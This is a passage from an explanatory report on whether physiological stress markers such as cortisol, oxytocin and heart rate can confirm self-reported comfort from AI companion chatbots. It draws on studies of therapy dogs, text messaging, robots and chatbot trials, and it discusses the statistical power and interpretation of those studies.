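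A drug can also push two markers in opposite directions. Andrews and Pruessner (2013), in *The Combined Propranolol/TSST Paradigm*, gave propranolol to 15 men before a stress test and a placebo to 15 others. The men on propranolol had lower heart rates and a larger rise in cortisol, but their self-rated stress did not differ significantly from the placebo group's. A researcher checking those ratings would conclude that the propranolol group was calmer than the placebo group if they used heart rate, but more stressed if they used cortisol.

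Weak agreement doesn't show which measure is at fault. People use rating scales differently, and many researchers ask about mood or anxiety when they want to know about stress. Ali and colleagues took their 2017 result as a reason to question how researchers measure felt stress. But poor questionnaires would not make cortisol a good measure of how someone feels. The fourth premise requires self-ratings and cortisol to track the same benefit, and in most of these studies they do so only loosely.

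### Disputes over measuring oxytocin

Researchers have to measure oxytocin in blood, saliva or urine, and it is unclear how well these levels reflect how much the brain releases, which is usually what researchers want to know. This makes oxytocin an uncertain marker of companionship, despite its link to social bonding.

Large proteins in blood can interfere with laboratory tests for oxytocin unless technicians remove them first, a step called extraction. *Oxytocin—a social peptide*, a critique of the literature, describes an influential study of pregnant women in which the researchers skipped extraction and reported oxytocin levels of about 300 picograms per millilitre, roughly 100 times the usual level. Ten of the 20 most prominent papers on measuring oxytocin in people also used unextracted blood.

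Saliva is easier to collect than blood and contains less protein. *Advances in human oxytocin measurement*, a review that recommends extraction for blood samples, is fairly favourable to measuring oxytocin in saliva, partly because salivary oxytocin rises after events known to raise it in blood. But scientists do not yet know how oxytocin gets into saliva.

Martins, Gabay and colleagues (2020) are much more doubtful in *Salivary and plasmatic oxytocin are not reliable trait markers*. Almost two hours after they gave volunteers oxytocin through a vein, the level was still raised in blood but unchanged in saliva. Before any treatment, blood and saliva levels were practically unrelated (r = 0.10). A person's level also varied so much between visits that researchers would need about 13 saliva samples or 10 blood samples to get a reliable average.

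These estimates come from fewer than 20 volunteers, but they suggest that a single sample is a poor guide to a person's usual oxytocin level. Comparing samples within one session is easier to defend, because two blood samples taken 15 minutes apart in the same visit agreed closely.

Giuliano, Sacchettino and colleagues (2025) note in *Well-Being Indicators in Autistic Children and Therapy Dogs During a Group Intervention* that oxytocin levels in urine are hard to link to a brief event, and that it is still unclear what those levels mean. They prefer saliva, although they acknowledge that nobody has established exactly when oxytocin peaks in it.

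The dispute was still open in August 2026. In *Inhibitory control and stress biomarkers in response to social media stimuli*, researchers used a saliva test their own laboratory had validated, but acknowledged that the method "remains methodologically debated". Until researchers settle the dispute, a rise in oxytocin after a chat, or the lack of one, would be weak evidence of whether the user had felt companionship.

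### Why a small trial can miss a real benefit

Suppose a chatbot truly lowers self-rated stress by d = 0.4, and a marker changes by 0.2 standard deviations for each standard deviation of change in felt stress. The expected effect on the marker is then 0.4 × 0.2, or d = 0.08. The 0.2 is consistent with the correlations above, although a correlation across people differs somewhat from the effect of changing how they feel.

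Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level. With two equal groups, they need about 15.7 divided by d² people in each. That is about 100 people per group for the self-rating (d = 0.4) and about 2,450 per group for the marker (d = 0.08). None of the AI companion trials described earlier had 2,450 participants in total.

Even if a chatbot worked exactly as hoped, a trial with 100 people per group would find a significant marker effect only about 9% of the time. A null marker result in a trial of this size therefore does not refute the self-rated benefit.

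A significant result would also be hard to interpret, because it would greatly exaggerate the effect on the marker. With 100 people per group, the difference in the marker has to reach about 0.28 standard deviations to be significant, which is three and a half times the true effect in this example.

The number of people needed depends heavily on how closely the marker follows the feeling. If it moved half a standard deviation for each standard deviation of felt change, the expected effect would be 0.2 and about 390 people per group would be enough. Adjusting for readings taken before the trial can reduce that number further. The marker might also respond to something other than reduced stress, such as sitting still while typing. A change would then be easier to detect but would not confirm the self-rating.

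### Four possible results

If researchers compare a chatbot with a waiting list and measure both self-rated stress and one or more physiological markers, each combination of results has more than one possible explanation.

| | Marker improves | Marker does not improve |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-rating improves** | The chatbot reduced stress. Or expecting help improved both measures. Or sitting still changed the marker while people gave polite answers. | People felt relief that the marker does not register. Or the trial was too small, or the timing was wrong. Or people were polite, or had changed how they used the scale. |
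| **Self-rating does not improve** | The body calmed down but people felt no better. Or the questionnaire covered the wrong period. Or one of several markers improved by chance. | The chatbot did not reduce stress. Or the trial was too small to detect a benefit. Or people on the waiting list found help elsewhere. |

If the marker responds as weakly as in the example above, a well-run trial of a chatbot that works will most likely find that self-ratings improve and the marker does not. Sceptics look for the same result as evidence that participants were only being polite. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know in advance how strongly the marker responds to real relief.

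Improvement on both measures is less reassuring than it looks, because hope alone might produce both when the comparison group is a waiting list.

In the 2017 drug experiment, propranolol and dexamethasone suppressed the physical stress response, but people felt just as stressed. A company that measured only heart rate and cortisol could have presented those drugs as highly effective at making public speaking less upsetting.

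### Where markers are useful

A physiological marker is the right measure when the claim is about the body. If a company advertises that its chatbot lowers blood pressure, researchers have to measure blood pressure rather than rely on users' reports of feeling calm. Similarly, they have to measure cortisol to test a claim that daily chats reduce the cortisol response to exams.

Markers can also test an explanation of how a benefit arises. Suppose a developer argues that a chatbot relieves stress entirely by slowing the heart. If the chatbot improves self-rated stress by d = 0.4, heart rate should change by at least 0.4 standard deviations, and a trial with 100 people per group would have a good chance of detecting that. If the trial found no sign of a change, that would be evidence against the developer's explanation, even if users did feel better.

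Schuck, Zeiler and colleagues (2024) used cortisol in this way in *Acute salivary cortisol response in children with ADHD during psychosocial intervention*. They had already found that therapy dogs improved the results of social skills training for children with ADHD, but didn't know why. They randomly assigned 39 children to training with dogs or with realistic puppets, and measured cortisol during sessions in weeks 1, 4 and 8.

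In the later weeks, cortisol tended to fall faster in the dog group, as expected if the dogs helped by calming the children. Schuck and colleagues describe the week 4 difference as significant in their abstract. But the tests in their results, which cover the first 20 minutes of the session, have p-values of 0.056 in week 4 and 0.365 in week 8. The calming explanation is plausible but unproven, and a larger trial of the same kind could test it.

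Physiological markers may be most useful for people who can't reliably report how they feel, such as very young children or people with advanced dementia, but someone still has to interpret the readings. Giuliano and colleagues studied ten autistic children who attended weekly hour-long group sessions with dogs for 90 days. Parents thought the sessions had helped, but the children's cortisol rose significantly.

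The children's higher cortisol may have reflected distress, or excitement from throwing balls and calling dogs through a tunnel. The study had no comparison group. The cortisol readings also look unreliable, because the children's individual averages ranged from about 6 to more than 6,000 on the same scale. Better laboratory work could fix the readings, but researchers would still need to watch the children's faces and behaviour to tell distress from excitement.

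## What changes when the companion is text

A person stroking a dog feels its fur, warmth and movements, while a person typing to a chatbot feels only a keyboard or phone. If dogs lower heart rate or cortisol partly through touch, a chatbot can't produce that part of the effect, however comforting its replies. This is a problem for the sixth premise, that a marker means the same thing in both settings.

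### The routes a screen leaves out

A dog visit could affect the body in at least eight ways, and about half of them disappear in a typed conversation.

| Route | With a dog | In a typed conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Stroking fur, or feeling the dog lean against a leg | Missing |
| Warmth | The dog's body heat | Missing |
| Presence | Another creature breathing and moving nearby | Missing |
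| Movement | Walking, bending down, throwing a ball | Missing, apart from typing |
| Distraction | The dog takes the person's mind off their worries | Present |
| Attention | The dog seems pleased to see the person | Present, if the user sees the replies as attention |
| Self-disclosure | People can confide in a dog | Present, and often the main activity |
| Feeling understood | The dog can't answer in words | Present, and possibly stronger |

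The most obvious change is the loss of touch. Eckstein, Mamaev and colleagues (2020), in *Calming Effects of Touch in Human, Animal, and Robotic Interaction*, describe nerve fibres in the skin that respond best to slow, gentle stroking at skin temperature. They propose that this kind of touch signals safety and dampens the brain's fear response. Packheiser, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *A systematic review and multivariate meta-analysis of the physical and mental health*, pooled 85 studies of touch in adults and children. Touch moderately improved cortisol and blood pressure and had a smaller effect on heart rate. But most of the treatments were massages, in which someone else does the touching, so the results may not apply to petting a dog.

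A person's body may also respond to the animal's. *Evidence of Physiological Co-Modulation During Human-Animal Interaction* (Bargigli, Frassineti and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 studies that measured people's and animals' bodies at the same time. The two sets of measurements were significantly related in 22 studies, partly related in nine and unrelated in six. Many of the studies were small, and a match doesn't prove that the animal calmed the person, since a walk together would raise both heart rates. Still, a chatbot has no heartbeat or breathing for a user's body to follow.

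Friendly conversation doesn't seem to help as much as a dog does. *The Effect of Dog-Assisted Intervention on Student Well-Being, Mood, and Anxiety* compared students who spent 20 minutes with a dog, its handler, or both. Self-rated wellbeing and anxiety improved more in the groups with a dog than in the group with only the handler. But students who met only the handler may have been disappointed.

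Even a live dog doesn't always change physiological markers. In the pilot experiment *Effect of Dog Presence on Stress Levels in Students under Psychological Strain*, ten minutes with a dog before final exams improved students' mood more than the comparison conditions did. But heart rate and blood pressure did not change in the dog group, while blood pressure fell in both comparison groups.

The mechanisms that remain when the companion is text depend on what words and relationships mean to a person. Some evidence suggests that meaning alone can affect the body. In *The impact of physical proximity and attachment working models on cardiovascular reactivity*, participants did a cold pressor task, a standard stressor, usually holding a hand or foot in icy water. The University of Arizona's *Having a Partner Present* reports that thinking about a romantic partner limited the rise in blood pressure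 as much as having the partner there.

Writing may have a similar effect. Floyd, Mikkelson and colleagues (2007), in *Human Affection Exchange*, put 30 students through about 40 minutes of stressful tasks, including mental arithmetic while an experimenter told them to go faster. For the next 20 minutes, ten wrote an affectionate letter by hand to the person they felt closest to, ten only thought about that person, and ten sat quietly. Afterwards, cortisol averaged 0.82 micrograms per decilitre in the writers, 1.42 in those who only thought about the person and 1.24 in those who sat quietly.

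This evidence is weak because each group had only ten students. The reported p-value of 0.02 is for a one-sided test, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.04. But nobody replied to the letters during the session, so if the effect is real, it came from the writing. Some of any physical benefit from a chatbot could likewise come from what users type rather than what they read.

### Girls who messaged their mothers

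Seltzer, Prososki and colleagues (2011), in *Instant messages vs. speech*, tested whether written comfort affects hormones as spoken comfort does. They recruited 68 girls aged 7.5 to 12. Each girl arrived at 4 pm, so that cortisol's daily rhythm would affect everyone alike, and rested for half an hour. She then spent about 15 minutes taking a children's version of the Trier stress test.

The researchers then randomly assigned 17 girls to each of four conditions for 15 minutes. One group spent the time with their mothers, who were free to talk to them and hug them. Another group spoke to their mothers by phone, a third exchanged instant messages with them from another computer in the laboratory, and the fourth rested alone. The researchers told the mothers to be as emotionally supportive as possible. Afterwards, all the girls watched a neutral film for an hour.

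Thirty minutes after the stress test, cortisol in saliva was below its starting level in girls who had seen or phoned their mothers, but above it in girls who had exchanged messages or rested alone. Oxytocin in urine was higher after a visit or a phone call than after messaging or resting. A phone call affected both hormones about as much as a visit did, while messaging had about the same effect as no contact.

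The four groups did not differ significantly in how stressful they rated the task. The questionnaire asked how nervous the girls had been during the task, which ended before any of them contacted their mothers. Similar ratings therefore suggest only that the task was about equally stressful for each group, not that the questionnaire missed an effect that hormone measurements detected. Seltzer and colleagues report no rating of how comforted the girls felt afterwards, so the experiment can't show whether the messages made them feel better.

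Seltzer and colleagues think that the sound of a familiar voice explains the hormone results, and that written language may be unable to produce the same response. They also offer two other explanations. Girls of this age often message their friends but may not want to message a parent after an upsetting experience, so messages from a friend might have worked better. The mothers also typed more slowly than their daughters, and a girl who had to wait for comfort after asking for it may have found the exchange unsatisfying or even stressful.

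The messages were very similar. Most mothers asked how the task had gone, expressed love or confidence, or wrote about something unrelated, such as dinner. The mothers knew the researchers could monitor the conversation, which may have made their messages less personal than usual.

The groups were also smaller than they first appear. The statistics in the paper imply that the analysis included cortisol data from only 54 girls and oxytocin data from 55, or about 14 per group. Comparing two groups of that size can reliably detect only differences larger than one standard deviation. The similar cortisol levels after messaging and after resting alone therefore don't rule out a moderate benefit from the messages.

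The oxytocin result needs extra caution because urine levels are hard to interpret. *The Trier Social Stress Test as a paradigm to study how people* also notes that nobody had directly shown that oxytocin causes the calming effect of social support.

These findings are difficult to apply to adults and chatbots. A chatbot replies within seconds, so slow typing would not be a problem, and adults who choose to confide in one are presumably comfortable with text. But the girls' messages came from their mothers, and if those did not lower cortisol, similar messages from a computer program seem even less likely to.

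### Texts from partners and strangers

Studies of adults give a more mixed picture. Hooker, Campos and Pressman (2018), in *It just takes a text*, measured blood pressure and heart rate in 75 young women before, during and after a shortened Trier test. Each woman's boyfriend or husband sat in another room. The researchers had 25 of the men send two supportive texts, such as "You could talk about how hard working you are," and another 25 send two mundane ones, such as "It's cold in here." The remaining women received no texts, and none of the women could reply.

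Systolic blood pressure, the peak pressure with each heartbeat, rose least in the women who received mundane texts such as "It's cold in here." Supportive texts made no significant difference to blood pressure compared with no texts, but the women who received them felt more supported, loved and cared for than the other women did. Blood pressure and self-ratings would therefore lead a researcher to choose different messages.

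Hooker and colleagues suggest that the supportive texts reminded the women that someone was about to judge them, while the mundane ones may have reminded them of their partner or distracted them. But the finding is fragile, because the difference between mundane texts and no texts was barely significant (p = 0.047), and neither diastolic blood pressure nor heart rate showed an effect. Systolic pressure also took longer to return to normal after mundane texts. The women rated how supported they felt, not how stressed, so both measures may have been accurate.

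*Text Messaging Reduces Analgesic Requirements During Surgery* (Guillory, Hancock and colleagues, 2015) found a clearer benefit from text in patients having operations under regional anaesthesia. The outcome was their need for painkillers, rather than a questionnaire score or one of the usual markers. According to HCPLive's *Surprising way to manage post surgery pain, no prescription required*, the 98 patients either texted a friend or relative, had a getting-to-know-you conversation by text with a research assistant, played Angry Birds, or had no phone.

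| Activity during surgery | Patients who needed extra pain relief |
|---|---|
| No phone | 12 of 25 |
| Playing a game | 8 of 25 |
| Texting a friend or relative | 4 of 23 |
| Texting a stranger | 3 of 25 |

These numbers follow from the results that WRAL TechWire reprints. Both texting groups needed extra pain relief significantly less often than patients without a phone, but the difference was not significant for the game players. Guillory and colleagues conclude that texting works better than distraction. But the gap between 3 and 8 patients in groups of 25 could easily be due to chance, so distraction might explain much of the benefit.

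The patients who texted a stranger are the most similar to chatbot users, because they had no existing relationship with the person replying. Patients are also unlikely to go without pain relief during an operation just to please a researcher. But these patients knew they were texting a person, so the study doesn't show whether a program would have helped as much.

*Supportive texts from partners ease stress* (2025) describes research at Cornell University in which students received short texts before stressful events such as exams. A text from a romantic partner, even one as brief as "Good luck", improved their mood compared with no text or texts from strangers. The length and content of the message made no difference. The researchers think the texts helped because the students knew someone cared. A user who doesn't believe that a chatbot cares may therefore miss that benefit.

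Self-ratings can also show that text is weaker than meeting in person, so people don't simply give every friendly exchange the same high score. *Not such fast friends* randomly assigned 286 pairs of strangers to an intimate conversation or small talk, face to face or by text. People felt more connected after talking face to face than after texting, and after intimate conversation than after small talk. UBC Okanagan's *Talk, don't text in times of stress, says UBC research* (2017) describes a study in which young adults were about equally satisfied with a friend's support in person and by text, but support by text did less for their mood.

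### Two opposite conclusions

Suppose chatbot users say they feel comforted, but their cortisol stays as high as that of people who sat alone. A sceptic could conclude that text gives no bodily relief and therefore doubt the users' reports. A defender of self-ratings could conclude that cortisol was the wrong test because it doesn't register the kind of comfort text gives. The experiment with mothers and daughters can't settle this, because it has no rating of how the girls felt after the messages.

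Researchers could start by checking whether a marker such as cortisol can detect relief that comes from written words. They could text people who are waiting to give a stressful speech that the speech is cancelled. Nearly everyone would be relieved. If their cortisol then fell faster than that of people who were still waiting, this would show that cortisol can respond to text. A chatbot's failure to lower it would then be some evidence against the chatbot, although comfort brings milder relief than a cancelled speech. If cortisol did not respond even to the cancellation, it would be a poor test of any chatbot.

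Researchers could use recordings to test whether cortisol responds to comfort or just to a familiar voice. If a recording of a mother reading a recipe lowered her daughter's cortisol as much as one of her offering sympathy, the sound of her voice would be enough to explain the effect. An unchanged cortisol level after a typed conversation would then be weak evidence of how comforting the conversation was.

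Researchers could also record outcomes other than self-ratings and hormones, such as whether users sleep better, return to a task they had been avoiding, or need less pain relief. If a chatbot's messages improved these outcomes more than an activity that users expected to help just as much did, while cortisol stayed the same, cortisol would be the wrong test. If only self-ratings improved, and the other activity improved them just as much, expectation or politeness would be a more likely explanation.

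The evidence on whether text can affect the body is mixed. The letter-writing experiment and the surgical study suggest that it can, but Hooker and colleagues found that women could feel supported by a text without any drop in blood pressure.

The sixth premise is therefore unreliable. With a dog, a fall in cortisol may come partly from touch or another creature's presence, which a chatbot can't provide. Chatbot researchers can't use results from animal-assisted therapy to predict how large a fall to expect, or whether to expect one at all.

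### Typing, privacy and timing

Using a phone changes the markers even if the conversation has no emotional effect. *Psychophysiological patterns during cell phone text messaging* (2009) monitored 12 students who were very familiar with texting. Their heart rate, breathing rate, skin conductance and muscle tension rose while they sent and received messages, and most didn't notice the changes. The study was small, and phones have changed since. But if typing still has this effect, a chatbot user could truthfully report feeling calmer while their heart beats faster. Comparing that user with someone sitting still would make the chatbot look stressful.

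Privacy is harder to preserve. People may confide in a chatbot because nobody is watching, and sensors and a researcher in the next room could make them hold back. That would weaken one of the few ways a text companion can still help, which is by getting people to disclose things about themselves. In the experiment with mothers and daughters, the mothers knew that others might read their messages and wrote similar ones, which shows how this could happen.

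Saliva samples are also harder to time for chatbot use than for a dog visit, because chatbot use has no fixed sessions. Suppose a user writes to a chatbot at 2:00, 2:20 and 2:50 pm. A sample taken at 3:00 would be timed right to capture the cortisol response to the 2:20 exchange, but it could also reflect the 2:00 exchange or whatever made the user write again.

A wristband could record heart rate all day, but climbing stairs, drinking coffee and arguing would also affect the readings. People often turn to a chatbot when they are upset, so their heart rate may be higher during chats than at other times even if the chatbot helps. It may also fall afterwards because the upset has passed. Comparing chats with the rest of the day could therefore make the chatbot seem to cause stress, and comparing the start and end of each chat could make it seem to relieve stress, even if it had no effect.

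### Voices and breathing robots

Some AI companions speak, which restores part of what text leaves out. The girls who phoned their mothers had much the same hormone levels as those who met them in person, so voice may be enough to produce a bodily response without touch. But the girls were hearing a voice they knew and loved, and a chatbot's voice is synthetic and at first unfamiliar. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, voice users ended slightly less lonely than text users, but the trial did not measure hormones.

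*Intimacy in Phone Conversations* describes a method first used in Japan, in which people talk to a stranger either on an ordinary phone or while hugging a human-shaped pillow with a phone inside. In the Japanese experiment, cortisol was lower with the pillow. Since everyone hears a human voice, the comparison shows what hugging adds to a conversation.

Other companions rely on touch alone. For *Haptically Experienced Animacy Facilitates Emotion Regulation*, Vyas, Guta and colleagues (2026) built a furry, roughly spherical 800-gram robot that sits on a person's lap. It doesn't speak or respond to the person. Thirty adults stroked it for 75 seconds at a time while it was switched off, imitating breathing, or imitating both breathing and a heartbeat. They wore headphones to mask the sound of the motor.

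Heart rate was about one beat per minute lower when the robot moved than when it was switched off, and participants rated their mood as more pleasant. Anxiety was significantly lower with the breathing-only version, by 0.73 points on a scale from 6 to 24, but not with the version that also had a heartbeat. Skin conductance did not differ significantly. All but one participant preferred the robot when it moved.

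Self-ratings and a physiological marker therefore improved together, but the changes were small. In the Thai study by Yotanyamaneewong and colleagues, students' average pulse fell by three beats per minute before they met a dog. Participants in the robot experiment also had no stressful task to recover from, and they could feel whether the robot was moving, so expectation may have contributed. Because they stroked the robot in every condition, the experiment shows the effect of lifelike movement, not of touch. The experiment also didn't include a typed conversation for comparison.

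The readings also varied with what the robot meant to each person. One participant's heart rate and skin conductance rose markedly when the robot stopped moving, because it reminded them of a pet's death. Of the 13 people who preferred the heartbeat, seven had a lower heart rate with it than with breathing alone, four had a higher one and two showed no change. Vyas and colleagues warn that either a rise or a fall in heart rate or skin conductance could reflect positive engagement, depending on the person.

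Touch from a robot may also help the body more than the mind. Packheiser and colleagues found that touch from objects or robots had about the same effect on physical outcomes as touch from people (0.56 against 0.51 standard deviations), but a smaller effect on mental outcomes such as anxiety and depression (0.34 against 0.58). A researcher who measured only physical outcomes would have missed this difference.

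## What bodily measurements during chatbot conversations have found

Only a few researchers have recorded people's bodily responses to a chatbot, an on-screen character or a talking robot. Their studies test the sixth premise most directly because they measure markers during the conversation itself. Most of the studies are small, and several tested something other than companionship, such as a medical consultation or a brainstorming session. In three of the studies, a hidden person operated the machine.

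### Activation is not harm

The largest study found that conversation is physiologically demanding whether the partner is a person or a chatbot. In *Physiologically Stressful, Socially Connecting*, Proctor and colleagues randomly assigned 297 people to a human conversation, a chatbot conversation or a control condition. Heart rate variability fell in both conversation groups, but talking to a person reduced loneliness and increased feelings of connection more than talking to the chatbot did.

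Heart rate variability usually falls under strain, but it also fell in the people who talked to a human, and they gained the most. Its fall during the chatbot conversations is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot was bad for people. Heart rate variability also falls during many harmless activities, including climbing stairs and concentrating on a hard sum. Speaking changes breathing, which directly affects the time between heartbeats. A brief fall during a conversation is very different from low variability at rest over many months, which researchers associate with chronic stress.

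Proctor and colleagues propose that talking to a person takes physical effort in the short term but brings larger psychological rewards, which they call "social activation energy". Effort can't be the whole explanation, because chatbot users' bodies also reacted, yet the users gained less.

These results appeared as a conference poster in May 2026, and no full paper seems to have followed. The published abstract gives no averages or effect sizes and doesn't describe the control condition. If the control group sat quietly, the fall in variability may show only that holding a conversation is more work than sitting still.

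A much smaller study found a slight change in the opposite direction. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), 12 peer supporters typed messages to a simulated client. Heart rate variability rose in seven of them once the chat began, and average heart rate fell by about two beats per minute. If rises and falls were equally likely, at least seven of 12 people would show a rise about 39% of the time. The supporters may also have been tense before the chat started, and they were giving support rather than receiving it.

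Lower activation can be just as hard to interpret. In *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026) had 35 people aged 70 or over talk to a human and to Navel, a humanoid robot 72 centimetres tall, in random order. An operator in another room chose the robot's lines from a script. A radar sensor detected heartbeats from tiny chest movements, so nobody had to wear a device.

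Overall stress did not differ significantly between the two conversations, but heart rate was slightly lower with the robot. Yamamoto and colleagues suggest that people were more relaxed with it, but they may instead have been less involved. In the study by Proctor and colleagues, the conversations that reduced loneliness most also increased physiological arousal, so a lower heart rate doesn't necessarily indicate better company. Participants' own views don't resolve this, because the questionnaire reported with the heart rate data covered only the robot.

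### Bad news from a supposed AI physician

Cortisol and self-rated stress did give consistent results in one experiment, although it used no AI. Mayer, Swysen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations*, asked 163 healthy adults in Heidelberg to act as patients receiving a genetic test result for Huntington's disease, a severe inherited brain disorder. In the first interview, a physician told them they had a one-in-three chance of having the disease. In the second, after a short break, they received a positive result. The participants knew that nobody had really tested them.

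The researchers randomly assigned people to a physician in person, a physician on a video call, a text chatbot or a talking avatar. They told the last two groups that an AI was running the consultation, but a researcher chose the replies, mostly from a prepared script. The same three researchers also played the human physicians, and all participants received the same medical information.

Participants gave saliva five times and, after the second interview, rated how stressful and challenging the situation had been.

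| Consultation | Self-rated stress (0 to 100) | Fall in cortisol compared with the in-person group |
|---|---|---|
| Physician in person | 63.3 | – |
| Physician on video | 63.7 | Not significantly different (p = 0.713) |
| Text chatbot | 51.1 | Not significantly different (p = 0.170) |
| Talking avatar | 53.0 | Faster (p = 0.046) |

When Mayer and colleagues combined the groups, stress averaged 52.1 with a supposed AI physician and 63.5 with a human physician (d = 0.46), and cortisol fell about one and a half times as fast in the AI groups. They had predicted that an AI physician would be more stressful.

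The evidence is weaker for the text chatbot, which most resembles an AI companion. Its users rated their stress 12 points lower than the in-person group did, but neither that difference nor the difference in cortisol was significant. Groups of about 40 people are too small to reliably detect a difference of that size. The avatar's cortisol result lost significance when the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other characteristics (p = 0.107), but the result for the combined groups remained significant.

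Cortisol fell in all four groups, even though everyone was hearing bad news. People may have been most nervous before the consultation began, and cortisol's usual decline over the day probably contributed too. The experiment therefore shows how quickly cortisol fell, but little about how strongly people reacted to the diagnosis.

It is also unclear whether less stress was an improvement. Participants who had moments of feeling that they might really have Huntington's disease reported more stress. The avatar group had this feeling least, averaging 32 out of 100 compared with 45 to 48 in the other groups, although the difference was not significant. The avatar may have been less upsetting partly because the scene was less convincing.

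That explanation doesn't fit the text chatbot, which was about as convincing as the human physicians. Its users answered only 86% of the closed questions about the consultation correctly, compared with 96% in the video group and 94% in the avatar group, so they may have taken in less of the news. A real patient who stayed calm because they had missed some of the news would be worse off, and neither a stress rating nor a saliva sample would detect the misunderstanding.

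A human produced every reply, so the experiment can't show how an AI's own replies affect people. It mainly tests what happens when people believe they are talking to a machine. It doesn't fully isolate that belief, because the conversations also differed in whether people read text, heard a voice or saw a face, and no group exchanged text messages with someone they knew to be human. The researchers collected the data between May and October 2022, when few participants would have used a capable chatbot.

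The results can be reconciled with those of Keung and So, whose participants rated a chatbot's support higher when they thought it was human, because a machine can seem both less supportive and less intimidating. Mayer and colleagues suggest that people felt less judged by a supposed AI. Feeling less judged is also one explanation for why women in an earlier experiment reacted less to stress beside their dog than beside a friend. If that is right, an AI companion's physical benefit might depend on the topic and be largest for things a user would be embarrassed to tell a person.

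### Four weeks with a chatbot and a ring

*MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer and recorded their heart rate in everyday life. Sixty adults from a university community talked to a stress-support chatbot every other day for four weeks. Before each chat, they recalled a recent stressful event. The chatbot then discussed it with them and suggested a coping exercise, such as slow breathing.

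Half the participants wore a smart ring, and their chatbot received summaries of their sleep, activity and heart rate. The other half used a version that remembered only earlier conversations. Each person's group depended on which flyer they had answered, whether a ring was available and how many places were left, so assignment was not random.

Both groups felt better after chatting. Early in the study, ratings of how pleasant people felt rose by about 0.5 points on a nine-point scale in the ring group and 0.8 points in the other, and people also felt less tense. The groups did not differ significantly. But everyone had just been thinking about something stressful, so their mood might have recovered without a chatbot.

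In the ring group, heart rate averaged 80.7 beats per minute in the hour before a conversation, 76.4 during it and 80.4 in the hour after. Shimgekar and colleagues do not attribute the drop to the chatbot. People may have calmed down, but they also usually sit down to chat and may have been walking around before and afterwards. The other group had no rings, so nobody knows whether their heart rates followed the same pattern.

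The three averages also come from different sets of conversations. The researchers had heart rate data for the hour before 290 sessions and the hour after 290, but for only 107 of the conversations themselves. The records contained about one reading every five minutes, so short chats may often have had none. The average during conversations could therefore mainly reflect the longer ones.

Measurements from the hour after the chat are a better guide to whether any calming effect lasted. People reported feeling better as soon as they finished, but their average heart rate over the next hour was almost the same as before they started. Their ratings may still have been accurate, because an hour of ordinary activity could easily hide a few minutes of calm in that average.

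Changes over the whole month were no clearer. Daily heart rate fell slightly, but its correlation with the number of the nearest session was only −0.07, so session number accounted for about half a percent of the variation. The ring also classified minutes as high stress or high recovery, and both became more common after the first sessions. Shimgekar and colleagues suspect that the ring was still adjusting to each wearer. Someone who looked at only one of these two measures could have concluded that the chatbot was helping people or making them worse.

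Scores on the Perceived Stress Scale fell from 23.9 to 20.5 in the ring group and from 22.4 to 21.6 in the other group, but the rates of decline did not differ significantly. The ring group started higher, so some of its improvement may have been a return to normal after an unusually stressful period.

Another problem with using the ring to check self-ratings is that the chatbot told users about their readings. It mentioned their activity in 72% of sessions and their heart rate in 45%. In one conversation, it told a participant that their body was "showing signs of stress". Hearing this may make a person worry, as false genetic results did in the experiment by Vogel and colleagues, so the self-rating is no longer independent of the reading.

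Users also noticed mistakes by the system. The chatbot described one user's sleep as bad, although the user had slept well and the ring had given the night a high score. Almost half of the ring users who gave feedback reported problems with the sensor or tracking. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to trust the user's own account whenever it conflicted with the data, the opposite of what the sceptic proposes.

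### Anxiety and heart rate falling together

The best evidence that self-ratings and a bodily marker can improve together comes from a trial of structured therapy. Fang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing large language models in virtual CBT for university students' academic anxiety*, recruited 60 students in Wuhan who were anxious about their studies. They randomly assigned 20 to cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) with an AI character in virtual reality, 20 to the same kind of therapy with a human counsellor, and 20 to a weekly tip about academic wellbeing. CBT teaches people to question anxious thoughts and face situations they have been avoiding. Both therapy groups had a 50-minute session each week for four weeks.

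Anxiety scores and heart rate fell significantly more in the AI and human therapy groups than among students who received only tips. The two therapy groups did not differ significantly, but with only 20 students per group, the study could easily have missed a meaningful difference. Skin temperature, the other bodily measure, showed no significant effect.

One could fairly read the heart rate result as confirming the students' reports, but it doesn't rule out an effect of expectation. Students who received weekly therapy had much more reason to expect improvement than students who received a tip, and placebo trials suggest that expectation can change physical measures such as blood pressure. The AI sessions could also include breathing exercises, which might lower heart rate whether or not a student felt less anxious about exams.

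The AI also had little in common with a companion app. It followed a fixed therapy procedure and drew on a library of professional material, and researchers with mental health experience supervised the sessions. Students practised stressful situations, such as class presentations, in a virtual room. The trial gives some reason to think this programme reduced anxiety, but it doesn't show what effect an open-ended chat would have.

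A preprint, *Moods, Bots, and Bodies*, also found some agreement between self-reports and bodily measurements, but in this study the chatbot did worse than a teacher. Thirty university students wore sensors during a 25-minute brainstorming session with one or the other. Positive mood improved more with the teacher. The chatbot group reported more stress and discouragement, and had more total cardiovascular activation over the session.

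However, the groups did not differ in how their readings rose and fell. Students whose hearts were already beating faster at the start would have had a higher total even if the chatbot had no effect, and such a difference could easily arise by chance among 30 people. The students were also brainstorming, and a chatbot that frustrates a student who needs to produce ideas may still comfort them after an argument.

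### Voices and faces from before ChatGPT

Two experiments from 2021 used much older technology, so they are of little help in judging current chatbots. But they show problems of interpretation that better software won't remove.

In *Measuring Physiological Markers of Stress During Conversational Agent Interactions*, Datar, Ferland and colleagues expected people to find an unfamiliar voice assistant mildly stressful. They asked 21 students to give a speech in a mock job interview, then spend about nine minutes answering a computerised voice's questions about their schedules and any upcoming stressful events. A hidden person controlled the voice.

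Only the ten students who had rested at the start had a baseline. Their heart rate averaged 4.1 beats per minute above that baseline during the speech task and 1.2 beats below it during the conversation with the assistant. The assistant evidently did not alarm them, but this doesn't show that it soothed them. The conversation always came after the speech, and no group rested at that point instead, so their hearts might have slowed just as much without the assistant because the interview was over.

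Datar and colleagues also stress that heart rate at rest and heart rate with the assistant were very closely correlated (0.97). That correlation adds little, because it mainly reflects that people with fast resting heart rates tend to have fast heart rates during other quiet activities. It would have been just as high if the assistant had raised everyone's heart rate by ten beats per minute.

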